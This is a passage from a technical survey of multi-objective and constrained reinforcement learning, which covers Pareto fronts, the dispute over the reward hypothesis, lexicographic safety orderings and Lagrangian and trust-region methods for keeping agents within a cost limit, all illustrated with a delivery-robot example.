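Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell had shown that positive weights reach some Pareto optimal points of a convex set only in the limit. This does not happen in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Qiu and colleagues proved that the achievable values of such an MDP form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and that positive weights select every Pareto optimal policy.

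Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof of the second part. Take a Pareto optimal point $v$ and maximise the plain sum of the objectives over all achievable points that are at least as good as $v$ on each one. Only $v$ itself qualifies. Because the set is a polytope, this is a linear programme, and each requirement has a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$. By duality, $v$ then maximises

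$$\sum_i (1 + \lambda_i)\,v_i$$

over the whole set, and every weight in this sum is at least 1.

### Why weighted sums still miss most of the front

Weighted sums can in theory reach every Pareto optimal stochastic policy, but in the two-state example, trying a thousand random weights would find only three policies. If $w$ is the share of the weight on the second reward, Z is optimal when $w$ is below 1/2, X when it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and W when it is higher.

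The points between the corners have the highest score only at $w = 1/2$ or $w = 5/6$, where they tie with the corners. At 1/2, X, Z and everything between them score 7.25, so the algorithm may return any of them. A rounding error that moves $w$ from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the first return from 12.5 to 6.5. Most learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, because some deterministic policy is always good enough when there is a single reward. Lu and colleagues note that this bias excludes almost the whole front.

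#### A bonus for random choice

Their remedy is to add a bonus to every reward that depends on how the agent randomises:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha f\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr).$$

The function $f$ must be strongly concave, which means that mixing two different sets of action probabilities gives a bonus above the average of their two bonuses, and the gap grows as the sets differ more. Here $f$ is entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat edges of the front outwards, so each weight selects a single point, and a small change in the weight moves that point only slightly.

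The table shows the returns from $s_0$ with and without an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha = 0.5$. The returns exclude the bonus itself.

| Share of weight on second reward | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | (12.5, 2) | (10.6, 3.9) |
| 0.50 | Any point from X to Z | (9.5, 5.0) |
| 0.55 | (6.5, 8) | (8.3, 6.2) |

The bonus that produces this smoothness also slightly lowers the agent's return, because it rewards useless randomness too. At equal weights and $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is less than 0.1 below the true front. With $\alpha = 5$, the agent gets returns of (8.5, 5.2), and another policy could raise each return by 0.4.

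#### Choosing a point with the Tchebycheff distance

Qiu and colleagues prefer the Tchebycheff distance, which measures the worst shortfall from the ideal point, to the weighted sum. On a flat front, this gives each point its own weight. If the robot's owner gives reward a weight of $w$ and cost a weight of $1 - w$, the best policy takes route A on a share $w$ of mornings and route C on the rest. With $w = 0.7$, the expected reward is 8.2 and the expected cost is 6.2. She can therefore move along the front by changing $w$, whereas with the weighted sum she would jump from one end to the other.

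A smooth version avoids the distance's kinks and its ties between Pareto optimal and dominated options:

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,\bigl(z_i^* - v_i(\pi)\bigr)}{\mu}\right).$$

When $\mu$ is small, the largest shortfall still dominates the sum, but every shortfall adds something. Route F, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 6, tied with B under the ordinary distance. With both weights and $\mu$ equal to 1, B now scores 4.31 and F 4.69, so B's lower score makes it the better route. With too much smoothing, the method has the same weakness as a weighted sum. If $\mu = 10$ and the robot must stick to one route, A and C score 10.37 and B scores 10.44, so the method again fails to select B.

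Qiu and colleagues built an algorithm to minimise the ordinary distance. It repeatedly updates the policy, an estimate of the best achievable value of each objective, and the emphasis on each objective, which grows where the shortfall is large. They proved that the number of runs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Another version explores the environment once, without any weights, and can then compute policies for as many weights as the owner likes. This suits a real robot, for which each run is expensive. They extended both algorithms to the smooth distance, but left deterministic policies as an open problem.

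### The average outcome and the average value

All these results compare policies by their average returns, but an owner may care about how each run turns out. Let $G$ be the list of returns from one run and $u$ a utility function, which gives each list a single value. Röpke distinguishes

$$u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G]\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(G)\bigr].$$

The left expression is the value of the average outcome, and the right is the average value of the outcomes. They are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum but generally differ otherwise.

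Suppose the town fines the robot's owner 3 units for every unit of damage above 5, and each route always does the amount of damage in the table. If the town applies the fine to the average damage over many days, the equal mixture of A and C averages 5 and incurs no fine, so its value is 7, compared with 6 for B. If the town applies the fine to each day's damage, the mixture is worth 10 − 9 = 1 on days when the robot takes A and 4 on days when it takes C, which averages 2.5. B is still worth 6 and becomes the better choice.

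An agent that had discarded B because a mixture dominates it could no longer offer the better policy. Even a route that another single route dominates on average may be worth keeping. Suppose a tunnel is open on half of days, and a robot sent there gets a reward of 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, always at a cost of 5. The tunnel's average reward is 5, so B dominates it. But if the owner needs a reward of at least 9 for an urgent parcel and can't accept a cost above 5, the tunnel has a 50% chance of success, while B and C have none.

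How an agent randomises affects how much its returns vary between runs, even when the averages are the same. In the two-state example, it can get average returns of (9.5, 5) by drawing X or Z once at the start of each run, or by always taking $a_0$ in $s_1$ and tossing a coin at every visit to $s_0$. Returns vary less with the second method because repeated tosses partly cancel out within a run. Röpke therefore proposes comparing whole distributions of returns. In the thesis, Röpke defines one set of policies to keep for decision makers in general and another for those who maximise expected utility.

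### Three ways to learn a set of policies

#### Storing sets of values

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for each pair of state and action, which is its estimate of the best return after taking that action. In Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé published in 2014, the agent keeps a set of vectors instead. When action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the set is

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\,\text{ND}\Bigl(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

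The agent collects the vectors for all the actions available in $s'$, keeps the non-dominated ones (ND), discounts them and adds the average immediate reward to each.

Suppose that the submarine can reach a treasure of 5 by moving down one step. If it moves right instead, it can reach a treasure of 8 after one more step or 16 after two more. Without discounting, and with steps counted as negative, it stores (5, −1) for "down" and both (8, −2) and (16, −3) for "right". None of the three dominates another, so it keeps them all. Because it uses no weighted sum, concave parts of the front cause no difficulty.

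To collect the treasure of 16, the submarine has to keep track of its target. After moving right, it subtracts the step it has used from the target and looks for the action whose set contains (16, −2). Storage is a bigger problem, because if an action can lead to either of two states and each has ten vectors, the agent may have to consider a hundred combinations. Röpke writes that algorithms for Pareto fronts with concave regions had previously succeeded only in deterministic environments.

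#### One policy that takes the weights as input

Axel Abels and colleagues (2019) gave a neural network both the current state and the weights on the rewards as inputs. During training, the program draws new weights for each run, and the network learns how to act for all of them. What it learns for one set of weights helps with similar ones, and the owner can later change the weights without retraining. Runzhe Yang and colleagues (2019) refined the method so that the agent uses its solutions for other weights when they score better under the current ones.

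The jumps between corners make this kind of training unstable because the network has to learn a function that changes abruptly at certain weights. Lu and colleagues therefore added their entropy bonus to such an agent, creating CAPQL. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, splitting each robot's usual reward into its components. Over five training runs per task, CAPQL had a higher average weighted return than the earlier methods, and its results varied much less between runs than those of a version of Yang's method adapted to continuous movements.

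The test weights came from a narrow range around equal weights, so the results give little evidence about the ends of the front. The average weighted return also doesn't measure how evenly an agent covers the front, since an agent that has learned only a few good corners can score well. On the one-legged Hopper, stronger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but the strongest lowered the final return.

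#### Filling gaps with constraints

*C-MORL* (2025) combines weights with limits. It first trains several policies in parallel, each with its own fixed weights. It then uses crowding distance, as NSGA-II does, to find policies in sparsely covered parts of the front. It continues training from each of these policies to raise one objective while requiring the others to stay above a threshold.

In the two-state example, the first stage might find W, X and Z. Starting from X, the program could maximise the first return while keeping the second at 5 or more. This gives (9.5, 5), halfway along the edge that almost no weight reaches. The authors reported better coverage than earlier methods in tests with up to nine objectives. But the thresholds determine which gaps the method fills, and a neural network trained to satisfy them may settle on a policy short of the true front.

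### Searching a front region by region

Convexity doesn't help an owner who needs a deterministic policy. Röpke points out that people often prefer such policies for safety, accountability and interpretability, and Grand-Clément notes that random treatment choices may be hard to explain to health care practitioners.

Röpke's method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), divides the search for Pareto optimal policies into problems with one objective. For each problem, a solver looks for a Pareto optimal policy that beats a given reference point on every objective. IPRO then uses the result to rule out part of the remaining search space.

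For the robot's five routes, the program first finds the best route on each objective, A and C. Any other Pareto optimal route must have a reward between 4 and 10 and a cost between 2 and 8. The program then uses the solver to look for a route with a reward above 4 and a cost below 8, and the solver returns B. This leaves two smaller rectangles to search, one between C and B and the other between B and A. The solver finds no routes in either, so the program stops and returns A, B and C as the full Pareto front.

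The program can also stop early and state how much it might have missed. Before it finds B, an undiscovered route could differ from the nearest known one by up to 6 units on some objective. After it finds B, the bound is 3. Röpke proved that this bound never increases, and that the search reaches any chosen tolerance $\tau$ in at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (k_j - 1)$$

steps, where $m$ is the number of objectives and $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up. With a range of 6 and a tolerance of 1 for each objective, this is 11 steps for two objectives, 91 for three and about 51 million for ten.

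These guarantees assume that the solver always finds a suitable policy if one exists, but a solver that uses neural networks may miss it. If the solver failed to find B, the program would rule out the whole rectangle between A and C and wrongly report that the town had no compromise route. Röpke added a procedure that corrects such errors when a later discovery contradicts an earlier failure, but in this example there would be no later discovery. In the thesis's experiments, IPRO matched or beat existing algorithms, including some that rely on stronger assumptions.

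### When the objectives belong to different worlds

In all these problems, every objective describes the same world. Grand-Clément proves that stationary policies can then reach the whole Pareto front, provided that they may choose actions at random. But an engineer who is unsure how the world works may treat performance in each possible world as a separate objective, and then stationary policies may not be enough to reach the whole front.

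His example amounts to a robot facing two closed doors. In world 1 only the left door opens, and going through it is worth 1. In world 2 only the right door opens, and going through it is worth 4. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was and halves the value of whatever it achieves later.

| Policy | Value in world 1 | Value in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always try left | 1 | 0 |
| Always try right | 0 | 4 |
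| Try left, then right | 1 | 2 |
| Try right, then left | 0.5 | 4 |

A robot that remembers its first attempt learns from failure which world it is in. A robot with a stationary policy can't use this information, so it may try the same locked door again. If it tosses a coin before every attempt, it gets 0.67 in world 1 and 2.67 in world 2. A robot with memory can get 3.33 in world 2 and still get 0.67 in world 1 if it tries the right-hand door on the first attempt with probability 2/3 and switches doors after a failure. Every stationary policy in this example is dominated, and the values of the stationary policies don't form a convex set.

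If policies may use memory, the achievable values are convex again, so weighted sums can in principle reach the whole front. But finding the policies is much harder than in a single world, where the engineer can add up the weighted rewards and solve an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément reports that with two worlds, even maximising the equally weighted average of the two returns is NP-hard.

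## The dispute over putting reward and safety into one number

Finding a whole Pareto front takes far more work than training one agent on one reward. A designer could avoid this work by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward and training an ordinary agent on the result. Researchers disagree about whether a single number can always express what the designer wants.

### The reward hypothesis

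Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks reward and safety can be put into one number. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, given as a single number.

The best argument for the hypothesis comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, that person ranks gambles by the average of a single number. If the delivery robot's owner can compare any two policies, and her answers meet these conditions, then her preferences already weigh collisions against reward, even if she has never written the weight down. Suppose she gives every unit of damage the same weight. If she prefers route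 A (reward 10, damage 8) to route C (reward 4, damage 2), she accepts 6 more units of damage for 6 more units of reward, so she gives a unit of damage less weight than a unit of reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made the related claim that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

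Peter Vamplew and colleagues opposed this view, arguing in 2018 that ethical, legal and safety rules all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict, and that maximising one expected utility is poorly suited to this. In 2022 they replied to Silver and his co-authors in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. Skalse and Abate write in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) that this reply relies on qualitative arguments and biological evidence; the mathematical objections come from other work.

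### What a fixed reward cannot express

Csaba Szepesvári's post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses constrained MDPs as a counterexample. With a cost limit of 5, the robot's best policy is to take A or C with equal probability. No single reward makes this mixture the only best policy, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes A and C optimal on their own. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right Lagrange multiplier avoids this problem.

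He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice wins as often as she loses whatever she does, so she has no reason to prefer any move. She should still play at random, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and beat her. At a price of 1, the robot is in Alice's position because A, C and all their mixtures tie. Of these policies, only the equal mixture could not score worse if the price changed.

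#### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate extend the objection to most ways of combining objectives. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, based on the policies' expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ on $k$ rewards. A single reward $R$ expresses the task if, with the same environment and discount factor, its expected return $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2) \quad \text{exactly when the task ranks } \pi_2 \text{ above } \pi_1.$$

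The reward must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. They prove that if any such reward expresses the task, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

A task that doesn't rank policies by a weighted sum therefore has no equivalent single reward. So a single reward can't reproduce a ranking of policies by their worst objective, by how many targets they meet, or by return within a cost limit, except in special cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

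The proof relies on the fact that $J$ and the returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ are all linear in a policy's expected visits to each pair of state and action (its occupancy measure). If two policies have the same $k$ returns, the task ranks them equally, so they must also have the same $J$. Now take a policy that gives every action some probability, and shift its visits slightly. If the shift leaves all $k$ returns unchanged, it must leave $J$ unchanged too. Because everything is linear, the same is true of larger shifts in that direction. By a standard result of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ others do is a weighted sum of those others, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. (The published proof starts from an arbitrary policy, but a deterministic one would not work, because its zero probabilities can't go any lower.)

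The robot example shows why random choice matters here. Suppose the owner has a cost limit of 5, ranks the routes within the limit by reward, and ranks the rest below them by cost. Her order is B, C, D, A, E. If the robot must stick to one route, a single number can express this order, for example by giving the routes scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. But the equal mixture of A and C meets the limit with a reward of 7, so it should rank above all five routes. Its score is the average of 2 and 4, which only ties with D. No other scores would work, because the mixture must score higher than both A and C, and the average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

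#### Does the whole ranking matter?

A defender of single rewards could object that the designer needs only the best policy, and doesn't care how the reward ranks the others. Skalse and Abate concede that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markovian reward that makes it optimal. To get route B, the owner can set the reward to 1 for taking B and 0 for anything else, but she has to know that B is the right route before she can write this reward. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

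Even the easier standard excludes some tasks. The appendix of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A Markovian reward also can't express the task "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is any policy that mixes their actions.

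Other safety instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. In a town with a known map, the owner can list every street from which the robot can't get back to its depot and attach a penalty to each, but the list would be wrong in another town. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a single environment, but that no ordinary reward can express one in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

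### The axioms behind a single number

Bowling and colleagues work out what a person's preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis itself. The preferences are over gambles on histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. Their theorem has five axioms, and the first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

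| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R. |
| Independence | Mixing P and Q with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is preferred. |
| Continuity | If Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. |
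| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor fixed by that step. |

The preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markovian reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma(t)$, which may vary with the step $t$, such that the value $u$ of a history obeys

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

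Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. Its value is the reward for $t$ plus the discounted value of $h$.

A hard limit on expected cost violates two of the axioms, independence and continuity. With a limit of 5, the owner prefers C to A because A exceeds the limit. Independence requires her to keep that preference when each option is mixed equally with C. Mixing C with itself just gives C, with a reward of 4. The equal mixture of A and C meets the limit with a reward of 7, so she prefers it, which reverses her original preference.

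For continuity, call the equal mixture M. The owner ranks M above B, which has the same cost and less reward, and ranks B above A. Some mixture of M and A should then be exactly as good as B. But M already uses up the whole limit, so adding even a one-in-a-million chance of A puts the robot over it and drops the policy below B. With no chance of A, the policy is M, which is better than B. No mixture is equally good. (Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, but the option they describe as breaking the limit actually meets it.)

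Goals that violate only the fifth axiom are easier to repair. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between another 0 and 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it just received, but it can't do this if it acts only on the present. Letting the reward depend on a record of the first result solves the problem. The robot's owner could similarly keep a running total of damage and apply a penalty when one trip exceeds 5. Extra memory doesn't help with a limit on expected damage, because the preference reversal occurs in a single choice at the depot.

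Whether it is reasonable to violate the independence axiom depends on the kind of harm. People who live beside route A have reason to want each trip judged on its own, as the axiom implies. A limit on average pollution from a fleet of vans is easier to defend, because the harm depends mostly on the total, so a clean van offsets a dirty one.

### A reward that changes during learning

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, agree that a fixed reward is not always enough. They consider any problem that minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure, which includes constrained MDPs, and show that for some of these problems no fixed reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies. They therefore change the reward during learning.

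The method is a game between two algorithms. In each round, one algorithm sets a reward based on the policies so far, and the other runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. After $K$ rounds, the program averages the occupancy measures of all the policies. With suitable algorithms, this average is within an error of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the best solution, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the error.

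For the robot with a limit of 5, the first algorithm can adjust the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose the penalty starts at 0.6, rises by 0.2 for each unit of cost above the limit, and falls by 0.2 for each unit below it.

| Round | Price | Best route | Cost compared with limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | A | 3 above | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | C | 3 below | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 3 above | 1.2 |
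| 4 | 1.2 | C | 3 below | 0.6 |

The robot alternates between A and C, and the average of its policies is the equal mixture, which is the right answer. An engineer who stops training and installs only the latest policy gets either A or C instead. To get the mixture, she has to store the policies and draw one at random for each trip, or build a single policy with the same average visits.

Szepesvári observed similar swings in a small simulation where the weight on the constraint changed more slowly than the policy. When he made the weight adjust faster than the policy, the policy itself settled on the right mixture. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but that methods developed for a single reward are still useful for solving them.

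This result supports using ordinary learning algorithms for safety limits, but it doesn't support Sutton's hypothesis in its usual form. The agent receives one number at a time, but no fixed reward describes the goal. The limit of 5 appears only in the rule that changes the penalty weight.

### Safety first, with reward as a tie-breaker

A stricter alternative never trades safety for reward. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent first finds the safest policies and uses reward only to choose among them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for such orderings. Its motivating example is Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, in which protecting humans comes before obeying orders.

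A lexicographic ordering satisfies independence, because mixing two policies with the same third one shrinks the differences in their cost and reward but never reverses them. It violates only the continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping that axiom.

A large penalty can often select the same policy that the lexicographic ordering ranks first. Any penalty weight above 1 makes the robot take C, its safest route. With finitely many states and actions, some finite weight always selects the lexicographically best policies, although the designer may not know how large it has to be. But no single reward can reproduce the whole ranking, in which any loss of safety, however small, outweighs any gain in reward.

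#### When safety can always improve a little

A strict ordering rarely lets reward affect the choice, because ties in safety are rare. If the town opened a route with a cost of 1.99 and no reward, the robot would take it instead of C, giving up 4 units of reward to avoid 0.01 units of damage. The robot with the speed dial earns a reward of $6\sqrt{c}$ at an expected cost of $c$. If its dial goes down to zero, a strict ordering makes it stand still in the depot and earn no reward, because driving more slowly is always a little safer.

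Skalse and colleagues allow some slack, written $\varepsilon$. The agent first finds the lowest possible cost, then maximises reward over the policies that come close enough to it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \min_{\pi'} J_C(\pi') + \varepsilon.$$

With a slack of 1, the robot with the dial accepts a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 6. With a slack of 3, the robot with five routes can have a cost of up to 5, and again takes A or C with equal probability. Unlike a fixed cost limit, slack always allows at least one policy, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the robot can be. But slack doesn't guarantee any absolute level of safety. If the safest route had a cost of 800, a slack of 3 would allow a cost of up to 803.

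The slack has to be measured from the safest policy. If the owner instead treated any two routes with costs within 3 of each other as equally safe, she would prefer B to C and A to B, because the preferred route in each pair has more reward. But she would also prefer C to A, because C's cost is 6 lower. Her preferences would then be circular, which violates transitivity.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies another repair, a fixed threshold. When costs are below the threshold, the owner treats them as equally safe and compares rewards instead. This brings back the hard limit on expected cost, which violates independence.

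#### How an agent learns the ordering

In one of Skalse and colleagues' methods, the agent estimates each action's long-run value separately for each objective. In every state, it discards actions whose safety value is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest reward value. Suppose that at a crossing the expected safety penalty is 1.00 if the robot waits, 1.02 if it crawls forward and 3 if it drives on. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot rules out driving on, and crawls if that brings more reward than waiting.

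Small concessions at each step can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the loss on the first objective is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 5 units of cost, more than twice the total cost of route C. To guarantee the exact lexicographic optimum, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know beforehand. The guarantees also apply only to the final learned policy, so the agent may behave unsafely while learning.

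Their second method improves safety first, then raises reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep safety close to the level already reached. Each step amounts to following a weighted sum of the two objectives with weights that keep changing, so here too an ordinary learning algorithm can optimize for a goal that can't be written as a fixed reward.

### Whether safety must have a price

The two sides can accept these theorems and still disagree about which preferences count as reasonable goals. Suppose the robot is already at its cost limit of 5 and could deliver urgent medicine by raising its expected cost to 5.000001. An owner with a hard limit refuses, however valuable the medicine is. A defender of the reward hypothesis would say that she is mistaken, and that her limit is a rough substitute for a rate of exchange between reward and cost that she hasn't worked out. A critic would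 say that the limit is her actual goal, and that a theory of goals must allow for it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether independence and continuity are requirements of rationality or only assumptions that make a single reward possible.

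## Training agents to meet a safety limit, 2017 to 2026

An owner can set a hard limit without settling that argument, and an engineer then has to train an agent that keeps to it. The agent's policy is usually a neural network that changes a little at each update. Training methods differ in how they balance reward against cost in these updates, which determines the points on the Pareto front that the agent can reach.

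### Adjusting the price

Multiplier methods charge the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and adjust the price during training. After each round, the program applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises when the expected cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. (Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, print the rule with a minus sign before $\eta$, which would make damage cheaper whenever the agent did too much of it.)

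If the delivery robot always takes the best route at the current penalty weight, this rule leaves it alternating between routes A and C under a limit of 5, as in the example of Zahavy and colleagues' method. A smaller step size narrows the swings in the weight, but the robot still switches routes. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.3 to 1.2 and then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.01 and the same starting weight, it ends up alternating between 0.99 and 1.02.

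Agents that change gradually can swing too, because the price depends on all the past excesses. After a long period over the limit, the price is so high that the agent becomes too cautious, and it stays too cautious until enough rounds under the limit have brought the price down. Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel addressed this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They borrowed the PID controller, a standard tool for keeping a machine at a set temperature or speed. Its initials stand for the three terms that make up the price, which are proportional, integral and derivative:

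$$I_k = \max\bigl(0,\; I_{k-1} + K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d) + I_k + K_D \max\bigl(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The integral term $I_k$ is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term responds only to the current excess, so it disappears once the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even if the cost is below the limit. The engineer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

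The robot with the speed dial earns $6\sqrt{c}$ at an expected cost of $c$. If its cost limit is 4, the correct penalty per unit of cost is 1.5, the slope of the front at that point. In this example, the robot changes its cost in each round by the slope of its reward minus the penalty per unit. It starts at a cost of 5, with an integral term of 1.5 and an integral gain of 0.1. With the ordinary update, its cost falls to 3.5, climbs back to about 4.2 and keeps oscillating. With a proportional gain of 0.5 added, the cost falls only to 3.85 and then returns to 4 without crossing it again.

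No choice of gains solves the problem with the five routes, because the best route switches from A to C at a multiplier of 1. Multiplier methods work well on curved parts of a front, where each multiplier value corresponds to one policy. On a straight part, they may reach the points between the corners only as an average over many rounds, and they can't find an unsupported point such as route B.

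### Limiting each step

Achiam and colleagues had already proposed a different approach in 2017, called constrained policy optimisation. It doesn't carry a price over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the small change $\Delta$ to the network's parameters that raises return the most without breaking the limit:

$$\max_\Delta \; g \cdot \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) + b \cdot \Delta \le d, \quad \Delta^\top H \Delta \le \epsilon^2.$$

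Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, which show how fast each changes with the parameters. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. The last condition defines a trust region, within which return and cost are roughly linear in the parameters. A line search then carries out the update, shortening the step if the approximation is poor (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*).

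Suppose the robot takes A on 20% of mornings and C on the rest, and each update can change that share by at most 10 percentage points. Its expected cost rises from 3.2 to 3.8, then 4.4, then 5, where it stops because 5 is the limit. The robot's policy is now the equal mixture, which the multiplier method reached only on average. The updates reach the limit without exceeding it because the robot's expected cost is a straight-line function of the share. For a neural network, a straight line only approximates the cost, and the program estimates the cost from a limited number of runs, so an update can still push the cost over the limit.

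In 2021 Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan published CRPO, a simpler method that doesn't use a price. It raises return when the agent is within the limit and lowers cost when the agent exceeds the limit. With steps of 10 percentage points, the robot would alternate between taking A on 50% and 60% of mornings, at costs of 5 and 5.6. This swing is much smaller than the one between A and C, and smaller steps would shrink it further.

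### Learning the preference

The multiplier method combines two decisions, how to train a policy for a given preference and how to find the preference that meets the limit. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) separates these decisions. Its framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), was developed at DeepMind and treats return and cost as two objectives. One part of the program trains a policy for the current preference while another adjusts the preference until the policy meets the limit.

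The multiplier method is a special case of LP3. The preference is a weight of 1 on return and $\lambda$ on cost, the policy maximises the weighted sum, and the update for $\lambda$ adjusts the preference. LP3 lets the engineer replace the weighted sum, which causes the trouble on straight and dented fronts, with another way of combining objectives. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) reports that LP3 uses an algorithm called MO-MPO for this.

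#### How MO-MPO updates a policy

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MO-MPO, a method that avoids weights because they depend on the units of each objective. An engineer using weights to make a cleaning robot save energy has to decide how many square metres of clean floor are worth a kilowatt-hour. MO-MPO lets the engineer set how much influence each objective has on each change to the policy instead.

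The program first estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the expected return on objective $k$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then works out a separate set of action probabilities for each objective by making actions that are good for that objective more likely:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right).$$

The temperature $\eta_k$ controls the size of this shift. The engineer chooses a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far $q_k$ may move from the old policy in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The program then finds the temperature that matches the limit. An objective with a larger $\varepsilon_k$ has more influence, and one with $\varepsilon_k = 0$ has none.

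Finally, the program trains the policy network to fit all the distributions $q_k$ at once, with a further limit on the policy's total change. If the network can represent any probabilities and this limit has no effect, the new policy is the average of the $q_k$.

Suppose the robot chooses only between A and C, currently with equal probability, and both objectives have an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.08. The reward distribution gives A a probability of 70%, and the cost distribution gives it 30%. Their average is 50%, so the policy does not change. If the robot started with A at 60%, the first update would lower that to about 59.4%, and later updates would bring it closer to 50%. MO-MPO therefore settles on the equal mixture, although this is not the unique optimum of any weighted sum. Raising $\varepsilon$ for cost moves the final mixture towards C, so LP3 can search for the balance at which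 the policy just meets the limit.

Changing the units makes no difference. If the owner recorded damage in cents instead of euros, $Q_k$ for cost and the matching temperature would both be a hundred times as large, so $q_k$ would stay the same. In a weighted sum, the same change would make damage count a hundred times as much unless the engineer also changed the weight.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that MO-MPO found all the Pareto optimal policies in a popular test problem and outperformed weighted methods on simulated and real robots. They note that the method can't reach every compromise in tasks with continuous movements, because policy networks for such tasks usually output only a single action or a bell curve centered on a single action.

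### Resolving conflicting gradients

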